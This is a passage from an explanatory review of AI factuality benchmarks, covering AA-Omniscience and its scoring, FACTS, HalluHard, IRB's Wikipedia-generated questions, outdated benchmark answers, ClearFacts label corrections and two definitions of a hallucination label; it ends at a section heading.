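A language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" is for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. The grading instructions are inconsistent about extra detail. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference of "100 million", but in another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a reference of 28 million. Some grades may therefore depend on which example the grader follows.

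### The Omniscience Index and the hallucination rate

Models receive an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The scoring applies the penalty rule that Wei and colleagues described for SimpleQA, with a wrong answer costing one point. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers,

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

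Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, and so does a model that refuses every question.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. At launch, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions, and its index was 39 − 49, or about −10. Grok 4 also got 39% right, but its hallucination rate was 64%, so it gave wrong answers to 0.64 × 61%, or 39% of all questions, and its index was near 0. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right but led with an index of 4.8 because it guessed less often.

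A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 30 out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%. A model can also have a low rate because it rarely answers. One version of Artificial Analysis's results page lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

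Rankings also differed between subjects within AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

### Comparing AA-Omniscience with FACTS

Gemini 3 Pro, released soon after AA-Omniscience, ranked first on both that benchmark and FACTS Parametric. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its AA-Omniscience index was 13 and its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's. That puts its accuracy at about 53%, which, with an index of 13, means it answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly.

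The two benchmarks rank models differently below first place. Claude Opus 4.1 led Grok 4 on the Omniscience Index but was far behind it on FACTS Parametric, where the headline score is plain accuracy. The scoring rule does not explain the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues publish how often each model declined to answer, so the FACTS answers can be rescored with one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong one. Grok 4 then scores about 25 and Claude Opus 4.1 about −4, which puts Claude ninth of the 15 models.

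The remaining difference must come from the questions, the instructions or the grading. AA-Omniscience covers professional subjects, and its prompt encourages models to abstain when uncertain, which may help models that can detect their own uncertainty. The published results do not separate these effects.

### Version 1.1 and results in late 2026

Scores on the original questions rose during 2026. At one point, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. In October it released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or incorrect ones. It also renamed the index the Net Score. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so the firm warns against comparing scores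 across versions.

The grader has also changed. The team originally used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more than the other models they compared. Gemini 3 Flash later replaced it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna took over in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that rankings on its overall Intelligence Index stayed largely the same after the August update, but that index combines many tests, so this is only weak evidence that rankings on AA-Omniscience did too.

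Around the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon was next with 11%.

These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Carbon therefore ranks above Fable only if the scoring deducts more than about half a point for a wrong answer.

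### Keeping questions private

Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. FACTS therefore keeps half of its Parametric questions and slightly more than half of its Search questions private, and Kaggle, a Google-owned data science platform, runs the tests. AA-Omniscience originally published only 10% of its questions.

Developers check their own models on the public questions, so the private questions are much less useful if the public ones are not typical of them. When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, which shows that the public set is representative. Developers had not yet had time to train on the new public questions, so the result is not evidence that they won't. A gap that appeared later would be a warning sign that models had been trained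 on them.

Keeping questions private also makes a benchmark less objective. Haas and colleagues could find repeated questions and doubtful answers in SimpleQA because OpenAI had published all of it. Outsiders cannot audit private questions in the same way, so they have to trust Google and Artificial Analysis to find and correct their own mistakes.

### HalluHard: conversations with citations

Each question in FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience calls for one short answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers over three turns of conversation. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims.

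Outside programming, another language model extracts claims from the answers and searches for the cited sources. It can read whole web pages and PDFs, whereas SAFE reads only the short extracts returned by a search engine. A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. For example, one claim failed because it cited the SimpleQA paper as saying that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, the grader checks whole responses for invented software packages, invented functions and similar errors.

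The resulting "hallucination rate" is the percentage of claims, or of programming responses, that fail, so it is not comparable with the AA-Omniscience figure of the same name. It also differs from an error rate, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure.

Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time. The automatic grader agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Fan and colleagues don't report a kappa. If 80% of these claims failed, a grader that failed 80% of them at random would agree with the humans 68% of the time, so 87.9% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.62.

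Five models appear in both HalluHard and FACTS. A lower HalluHard rate is better:

| Model | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search | HalluHard, no search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning in HalluHard) | 55.8% | 77.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 74.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 75.9% |

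GPT-5 mini is last on all three tests, but the order at the top changes. Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 46 points on FACTS Parametric and trails it by 2 on HalluHard. Nearly all of Claude's lead on HalluHard comes from programming, where it failed on 25.7% of responses and Gemini on 31.7%. In the other three subjects, the two models are within about a point of each other.

Search also changes the order within HalluHard. Without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 (53.8% against 60.0%). With search, Claude had the lower rate (30.2% against 38.2%). Claude's advantage came mainly from research and medical questions, while GPT-5.2 did much better on programming. Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources matters. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could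 not open. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of missing or incorrect references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its sources still did not support 51.6% of its claims.

Error rates also changed over the course of a conversation, which a test that stops after one answer would miss. In subjects that required citations, rates rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

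## IRB: questions regenerated from Wikipedia as facts change

A reference answer can be right when a benchmark comes out and wrong two years later. SelfAware, a 2023 question set that tests whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a mark. SimpleQA avoids this by including only questions whose answers should not change, but that rules out current office-holders, prices, sports records and much else that people ask about. Other benchmarks are renewed instead.

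### How many old answers are out of date

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used benchmarks. They first used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a factual answer that can change. Three researchers labelled 150 questions to check the model's choices. Among these, it had found every time-sensitive question, and 90% of its decisions were right.

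A program then looked up the current answer to each of these questions over two days in July 2025. It tried Wikipedia first and then ran up to 15 Google searches, and a language model drew an answer from the results. The team counted a benchmark's answer as outdated if it differed from the answer found online. They also put the questions to eight language models and recorded how often a model's answer matched the current answer but not the benchmark's. The last two columns are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only.

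| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Reported as outdated | GPT-4o-mini marked wrong for a current answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% of 11,313 | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% of 3,270 | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% of 7,830 | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% of 817 | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% of 2,475 | 28.3% | 22.1% |

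The reported shares of outdated answers for BoolQ and Natural Questions are almost certainly wrong. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched both the benchmark and the web on 60.7% of the time-sensitive questions, so at most 39.3% of the benchmark's answers to those questions can be outdated. The Natural Questions share looks too low. If it were right, GPT-4o-mini would have given the current answer to nearly every outdated question, but it gave the current answer to only 37.0% of the time-sensitive questions overall. Both reported shares match, to two decimal places, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against the current answers, which suggests a copying error. The models' results imply a true share of roughly 30% to 39% for BoolQ and at least 35% for Natural Questions.

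Even the other figures reflect errors as well as outdated answers. People checked 105 of the looked-up answers and judged 89.5% accurate, with a kappa of 0.58. A reference answer can seem outdated because the lookup was faulty or because the answer was wrong from the start.

Most questions in these benchmarks are not time-sensitive, so the effect on a whole score is smaller than it appears from the table. Outdated answers make up about 1% of TriviaQA, 3% of SelfAware and 7% of TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini lost about 4.5 points for giving current answers. It also gained about 1.5 points for answers that matched the benchmark but no longer matched the web, so its net loss was about 3 points, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

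BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, and these passages also go out of date. Without the passages, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the web more often than the benchmark, by 4.4 percentage points, but with them its answers matched the benchmark more often, by 14.9 points. An answer that follows an old passage is correct in a reading test, even though it may be false today.

The main limit of Jiang and colleagues' study is its choice of models. All eight came out between July 2023 and September 2024, and all but GPT-4o-mini were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. None were reasoning models or large models. Newer models have learned more recent facts, so they may lose more marks when a benchmark's answers are outdated. Larger models in the Qwen family gave current answers more often, which is consistent with this.

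### From a cited sentence to a question

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole question set instead of correcting old answers. Its software generates questions and reference answers from a batch of Wikipedia articles and identifies the web pages that support them. Testers can run it again on newer articles whenever the old questions leak or become outdated. The benchmark is meant for testing retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and a language model answers from them.

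FACTOR also made its test items from Wikipedia, by falsifying sentences, but it took the original sentences as true. IRB checks each sentence against the page that a Wikipedia editor cited for it. It works in six steps:

1. The software keeps complete sentences that have at least one citation. If a sentence has citations in several places, the software splits it there.
2. A language model rewrites each part so that it makes sense alone, using the article's title, its introduction and the nearby sentences.
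3. The software downloads the cited pages, and the model judges whether any of them explicitly states the fact. If none does, the fact drops out.
4. The model turns the fact into a small graph, in which each link joins two things, such as a person and a prize.
5. The software hides one named entity in the graph, which becomes the answer.
6. The model writes the question, adding one link at a time. It then checks that only one answer seems possible and tidies the wording.

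The team found that the third step usually fails because of dead links, pages that did not download fully, or facts that appear only in video or audio. Mistakes by Wikipedia editors are seldom the cause.

Each graph can produce up to three kinds of question. A single-hop question asks for the hidden entity directly. A two-hop question joins two graphs and hides an entity in each, so answering it should require identifying one before finding the other. A false-premise question contains a deliberate error, and the correct response is to point it out. One published example asks which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*. The software had randomly replaced the real country, which the genus name suggests is China.

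A published two-hop question, 77 words long, has the answer Tiraspoltransgaz. This is the main gas company in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. The wording of the question implies a graph like this:

| First entity | Link | Second entity | In the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiraspoltransgaz | is the largest gas supplier in | Transnistria | The largest supplier in "a specific region" |
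| Transnistria | had heating shortages during | the 2025 Moldovan energy crisis | A description of the region |
| Tiraspoltransgaz | cut off gas to | Moldovan authorities' buildings in Bender and the Security Zone | Stated openly |
| Tiraspoltransgaz | cut off the gas in | about January 2025 | "roughly 9 months ago" |

The software hid Tiraspoltransgaz as the answer and Transnistria as the intermediate step. It also replaced the date with a phrase relative to 29 September 2025, the date of the Wikipedia copy. The supporting evidence is in Russian, so a system has to match an English question to a Russian page.

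The two intended steps are to identify the region from the heating shortages and then look up its gas company. A search for who cut off gas to official buildings in Bender could find the answer without the first step. A two-hop label therefore describes how the software built a question, which may take only one step to answer.

### Scores with and without retrieval

Do and colleagues ran the software on 2,000 recent articles, half from 2024 and half from 2025. It produced 1,838 questions in 16 hours and cost about $18 in GPT-4.1-mini fees. That is about one cent per question, compared with about €9 per claim for AVeriTeC's human annotation. The team used 1,000 of the questions in its tests: 738 single-hop, 62 two-hop and 200 false-premise.

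Eight models answered first closed-book and then with five retrieved pages. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Single-hop, closed-book | Single-hop, retrieval | Two-hop, retrieval | False premise, closed-book | False premise, retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39.4 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 24.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.3 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.4 | 80.4 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
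| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 81.0 | 66.1 | 8.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.1 | 80.6 | 66.1 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9 | 78.5 | 62.1 | 39.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7.7 | 73.5 | 52.4 | 31.0 | 20.5 |

Retrieval cut the gap between the best and worst models on single-hop questions from about 32 points to 10. There are only 62 two-hop questions, so those scores are much less precise, with a margin of error of about 11 points for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Scout scored well at spotting false premises without retrieval, but they also tended to call ordinary questions false.

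GPT-5's closed-book results show the benefit of recent material most clearly. The model correctly answered 48.4% of the ordinary questions from 2024 and 30.4% of those from 2025, a year its training data don't cover. With retrieval, it scored 81.4% and 83.5%. It could probably answer some of the 2025 questions without retrieval because recent articles and web pages often report older facts, so a question drawn from a new source may not be about something new.

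The retrieval test is easier than searching the web because the search program looks only through the pages that IRB collected, which always include the supporting pages. When the program put all the supporting pages in its top five results, GPT-5 answered 82.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55.4% when it missed at least one. Do and colleagues conclude that developers would gain more from improving the search than from using a better model.

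However, some of the apparent search failures were less serious than they look. When the search missed a supporting page, the models still correctly answered 40% to 54% of the ordinary questions they had got wrong closed-book. The team suggests that other retrieved pages contained the answer or enough clues to work it out. As in FEVER, the recorded evidence is incomplete.

### What the human check covered

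Two student volunteers independently judged each of 200 sampled questions, then discussed any disagreements. They passed 189, or 94.5%, with a 95% interval of about 90% to 97%. Of the other 11, ten were malformed and one had an answer that was wrong or not unique. The team does not report how often the volunteers agreed before their discussions.

The annotators compared each answer with the fact that IRB had extracted, without searching again. They could tell whether the answer followed from that fact, but not whether Wikipedia was right or whether another entity also fitted the description. They stopped at the first fault, so nobody judged the answers to the ten malformed questions.

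No question failed a further test meant to establish that every part of the underlying fact was necessary. But annotators had instructions to tick any part that contained information useful for answering. The description of Transnistria's winter would pass because it is useful, even though a reader could answer the question without it.

GPT-4.1-mini's role is a further reason for caution. It ran the pipeline that wrote and filtered the questions, was one of the two models whose grades the team averaged, and was one of the eight models tested. Its poor closed-book score shows no sign of a large advantage, but the filtering may have helped it with retrieval. The pipeline kept a fact only if GPT-4.1-mini could recognise it in the cited page, which removed the pages that the model is worst at reading. This may help explain why it came within three points of GPT-5 on single-hop questions with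 retrieval.

### Contorted questions and reference dates

IRB disguises details so that a system can't find the answer by matching keywords. It shortens "Cristiano Ronaldo" to "C. Ronaldo", writes 1.5 as "one point five", and refers to Japan as the country whose flag is shown in a small picture. Few people ask questions this way, so part of the score measures how well a system decodes odd phrasing. The disguise also doesn't work especially well. On questions with English evidence, BM25, a standard keyword search, outperformed all three newer search methods that compare meaning.

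Relative dates cause a different problem. When the team wrote one question, "roughly 9 months ago" meant January 2025, but to a reader in December 2026 it means March 2026. Such questions still work in a controlled test because the prompt supplies the original date, but they could mislead a commercial chatbot that assumes today's date or searches today's web. Testers have to treat the questions as if no time had passed, which loses some of the realism that recent questions are supposed to provide.

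### Other ways to stay current

*HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, regenerates questions to stop models from memorising the test. For each evaluation, a language model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages. To keep the difficulty steady, the team sorts pages into ten groups by how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links, and draws 500 from each. Over three runs, scores had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point. The team found 97.2% of a sample of the generated reference answers correct.

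This protects against leaked questions but does little about outdated facts, because the pages come from a fixed collection published in 2023. An old answer also doesn't count as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. Bang and colleagues want facts that the model has almost certainly seen, whereas IRB is meant to include facts that may be new to it.

*COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) takes its claims from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X in which volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. A note becomes public once enough contributors with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. GPT-5.5 extracted 15,992 claims about politics and finance, in five languages, from notes written in 2025. The benchmark labels a claim false if it comes from the post and the note refutes it, and true if the note supports it. Volunteers keep adding notes,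 and when X publishes a newer archive, anyone can run the same software on it.

The team waited about three months after the last notes before using the archive so that the ratings could settle, which means the benchmark always lags behind events. In an audit, the labels matched independent judgments of the facts for 90.3% of claims. Some mismatches arose when GPT-5.5 changed a claim's strength (for example, "the highest" versus "among the highest"). Others involved subjects on which informed people can disagree, such as the status of Kashmir, or notes that discussed a claim's background without settling whether it was true.

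At that rate, even a fact-checker that always agreed with the auditors would match only about 90% of the labels. Grok-4.3 had the best macro-F1, about 85.8, when given web search and the links cited in the notes, so label problems may account for a good part of its apparent errors. It scored 83.8 with web search alone, and no model scored above 71.6 without search. The labels may also be partly predictable from wording, as they were in FEVER, because the false claims come from misleading posts and many of the true ones come from the notes correcting those posts.

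*A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a project by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that puts the same questions to leading models every day instead of writing new ones. Full Fact's staff judge whether the answers are accurate, current, consistent, open about their sources and balanced on civic matters. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they collected answers for ten weeks and annotated the responses to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

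Repeating a question can show that a model answers it correctly one day and incorrectly the next. A new set of questions each time would not show this. But 22 questions are too few to rank models, and someone has to notice when a policy changes and update the reference answer.

Publishing the answers can also change later results. In a trial before the benchmark, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, before and after it published fact-checks of them. Some answers changed after publication, though multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. As with AVeriTeC, a chatbot that has found the fact-check may still be unable to judge a new rumour. The benchmark's later results could be affected in the same way, because its first report includes the questions and reference answers.

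Current news is another source of questions that models can't have memorised. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots still cited English Wikipedia most, and nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English. A chatbot's score on a story in Hindi may therefore depend on how well English-language sites covered it.

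### The cost of renewal

A new version of a benchmark makes it harder to tell whether models have improved. If last year's model scored 60% on the old questions and this year's scores 66% on the new ones, the new model may be better or the new questions may be easier. Regenerating LongFact changed the same models' scores by about 19 points.

HalluLens shows that careful sampling can limit this variation. With a standard deviation of one point per run, two models tested on different sets would need to differ by about three points for the difference to be unlikely to come from chance. That threshold holds only while the source pages and the model writing the questions stay the same. Do and colleagues report a single run on one generated set, so it is unclear how much IRB scores would vary between sets.

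Even perfect sampling would not make IRB versions comparable, because newer facts are harder for a model to answer from memory. GPT-5 scored 18 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. A developer who compared a model's scores on two yearly versions might wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

The safest remedy is to run the old models on the new questions, but this costs far more than writing the questions. IRB's questions cost about a cent each to write, but the team used only 1,000 of the 1,838 because running leading models on them was expensive. Companies may also have withdrawn some of the older models by the time a later version is released. Builders can instead carry a set of stable questions from one version to the next, or keep the questions and revise their labels.

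Scores for chatbots that search the web have an additional problem, because the web changes even when the questions do not. It can improve, as when a fact-check appears, or get worse. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the Pravda Network, a propaganda operation, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread just 207 false claims. A chatbot tested before and after such a campaign may give different answers even if its developer has changed nothing.

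Singh and colleagues therefore describe their web-search scores as estimates for one point in time. They plan to release the search queries and retrieved sources, partly because repeating the searches can cost tens of dollars per thousand sources. Grok-4.3 cited an average of 21.9 web addresses per claim, or about 78,000 for the 3,578 test claims. At $10 per thousand, one repeat would cost about $780. Other researchers will be able to use the released queries and sources to see what a model found in 2026, but not what a newer model would have found by searching the web at the same time.

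## ClearFacts and the Helsinki study: how far the labels can be trusted

New questions don't help if their gold labels are wrong. Most error estimates for factuality benchmarks come from the builders, such as OpenAI's figure of about 3% for SimpleQA. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined human labels from 14 public fact-checking datasets. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) at the University of Helsinki examined automatic labels, testing whether comparing an answer with a short reference shows that the answer is true.

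### Finding suspect labels

Each example in the 14 datasets has a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement. The label doesn't show whether the statement is true, but every fact-checker has to make the same judgment about support once it has found a web page. The labels in one dataset come from Factcheck-Bench. Other datasets cover news summaries, meetings, scientific papers and claims that combine several Wikipedia pages.

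Seo and colleagues first had a language model discard statements that nobody could check as written, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." This removed about 42% of the statements. They dropped another 3% that nearly copied the document, then balanced the labels so that about half of the remaining 1,749 examples were supported and half were not.

At roughly four minutes per example, two people would have needed some 230 hours to re-read everything. The team used language models to narrow the search:

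1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one of them contradicted the human label on 40% of the examples.
2. GPT-4o-mini, running under three different prompts, checked whether each dissenting explanation covered the whole statement, led logically to its verdict and justified every step. Explanations passed all three checks for 344 examples.
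3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these examples with the model's explanation. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both authors found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the example counted as mislabelled. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, it counted as a model error. All other examples counted as ambiguous.

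| Outcome | Examples | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The team corrected the 117 wrong labels and set the 159 ambiguous examples aside as a separate dataset, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 examples form ClearFacts.

### Ambiguity and error

Changing the label fixes a labelling error but not an ambiguous example, because informed people could defend either verdict. In one GrayFacts example, a betting company deletes an offensive tweet and a spokesperson calls the tweet a joke that meant no offence. The statement to be checked is that the company apologised, and whether this is true depends on what counts as an apology.

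Wording of this kind accounts for 29.6% of GrayFacts. In the largest group, 37.7%, the document gives incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the statement has a full name. Another 20.1% require outside knowledge. A news report about Manchester United, for example, supports a statement about the "Red Devils" only for a reader who knows the nickname. In 10.1%, the verdict depends on rounding, as when a document gives 1,000.3 and the statement gives 1,000.

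A written rule could settle many of these cases, as FEVER's rule about dual citizenship did for "Shakira is Canadian". But the 14 datasets had different guidelines, so a verdict correct under one dataset's rules could look wrong under another's.

Whether a problem example counts as ambiguous or mislabelled also depends on the annotators. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 examples, then reviewed many of their disagreements to remove slips. Annotators who were quicker to see a point as debatable would have classed some of the "mislabelled" examples as "ambiguous". The combined share of problem examples, about 16%, is therefore more reliable than the share for either category.

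### What random errors do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has two possible labels, a share *e* of its labels is wrong at random, and a system gives the right verdict on a share *a* of the examples. The system earns a point when its right verdict meets a right label, or when its wrong verdict meets a wrong label. Its measured accuracy is therefore

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

| True accuracy | Measured, 3% of labels wrong | Measured, 8% of labels wrong |
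|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 80% | 78.2% | 75.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With 8% of labels wrong, a perfect system scores 92% and a system that is right 95% of the time scores about 88%. If e is the share of wrong labels, the gap between any two systems is multiplied by 1 − 2e, here 0.84, so detecting it takes a larger sample. Random errors do not reverse the order of two systems, except by chance in a small sample.

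The second term is close to zero when the answer is a name or a date, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong reference. On a test like SimpleQA, measured accuracy is therefore close to a(1 − e).

### The ranking before and after correction

The corrections changed the ranking of the systems that Seo and colleagues tested. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to compare statements with documents, dropped from second to fifth. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with ranks in brackets.

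| Model | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 |
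| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind it. That shift matters more than MiniCheck's exact rank, since the models in fourth and sixth place are within half a point of it. If the label problems had been random, the order should have stayed roughly the same. Either the faulty labels favoured MiniCheck, the clean-up favoured the larger models, or both.

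The GrayFacts scores show how strong the second effect could be. Random guessing would score roughly 40 to 50 on these examples, yet o1 scored 9.4. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that every example is in GrayFacts because at least one model contradicted its label, so other models that read documents in a similar way will contradict the same labels.

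The same selection shaped ClearFacts. The team corrected labels that four large models disagreed with, but did not search for labels that only MiniCheck disagreed with. To limit bias, they left the four models out of the ranking. However, all the general-purpose models in the table were given the same instructions as those four, to judge whether the document "strongly" implies the statement. MiniCheck instead learned its standard from about 35,000 training examples.

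The prompt and the mix of datasets also affected the ranking, independently of the labels. With nine worked examples in the prompt, o1 beat MiniCheck on every group of datasets, even under the original labels. When o1 had no worked examples, MiniCheck still led under the corrected labels by 86.7 to 85.4 on a group of 11 datasets, but trailed by 60.0 to 81.9 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats.

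### Why 16% is not an error rate

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out nearly half the statements and balanced the labels. They also re-read only the 344 flagged examples, so if all four models shared a human labeller's mistake, it went unchecked. The 6.7% is therefore a minimum for this sample, provided that the corrections are right. The team mentions preliminary experiments in which few of the other examples had problems, but gives no figure.

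The corrections may be biased in the models' favour. Before deciding, the annotators read an explanation arguing that the label was wrong, which had already passed three checks for how convincing it was. Their instructions also encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully.

In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and one model flags labels for reviewers to check. It flags 60 of the wrong labels, which the reviewers correct, and makes the same mistake as the label in the other 20. It also flags 100 correct labels, and the reviewers accept its argument for 10 of them. The number of wrong labels falls from 80 to 30, but all 30 match the model's verdicts. The model's true accuracy is 88%, and its score against the labels rises from 84% to 91%. An equally accurate model with unrelated mistakes would score about 86% on the revised labels.

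The published totals imply that at least about 70 of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", because the number of "not supported" labels fell by about 180 and removing ambiguous examples can explain at most 159 of these. Human labellers may have overlooked support in long documents, as FEVER's annotators overlooked evidence in Wikipedia. Models may also label a claim "supported" when the document only hints at it. To separate these explanations, annotators would have to re-label examples without seeing a model's argument. If they also did this for a random sample of the unflagged examples, they could estimate the error rate.

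### Two definitions of a hallucination

The labels that Valjakka and colleagues studied are instead used to test hallucination detectors, which predict whether an answer is wrong from signs such as how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. Testing a detector requires many labeled answers. Researchers usually have a model answer questions from an existing dataset, then label each answer automatically by comparing it with the dataset's short reference answer.

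The comparison can follow either of two rules. Let *a* be the answer and *R* the reference answers. Write R ⊨ c if the reference gives enough evidence for a claim *c*, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts the claim. The label is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a): R ⊭ c]

y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a): R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

Under the first rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim the reference does not support. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific, checkable claim that is false.

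One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The whole answer is true, but the reference doesn't mention Victoria. The other answers in the table are invented.

| Answer | Reference rule (y_faith) | Factual rule (y_fact) |
|---|---:|---:|
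| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |
| I am not sure | 0 | 0 |

The reference rule makes sense when someone asks a model to summarise a document, because the summary should contain nothing from outside it, but it makes much less sense when the "document" is a single word. Both rules differ slightly from the one in SimpleQA Verified, whose grader judges only the part of the response that answers the question and so might accept the answer about Queensland.

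### The same answers under different instructions

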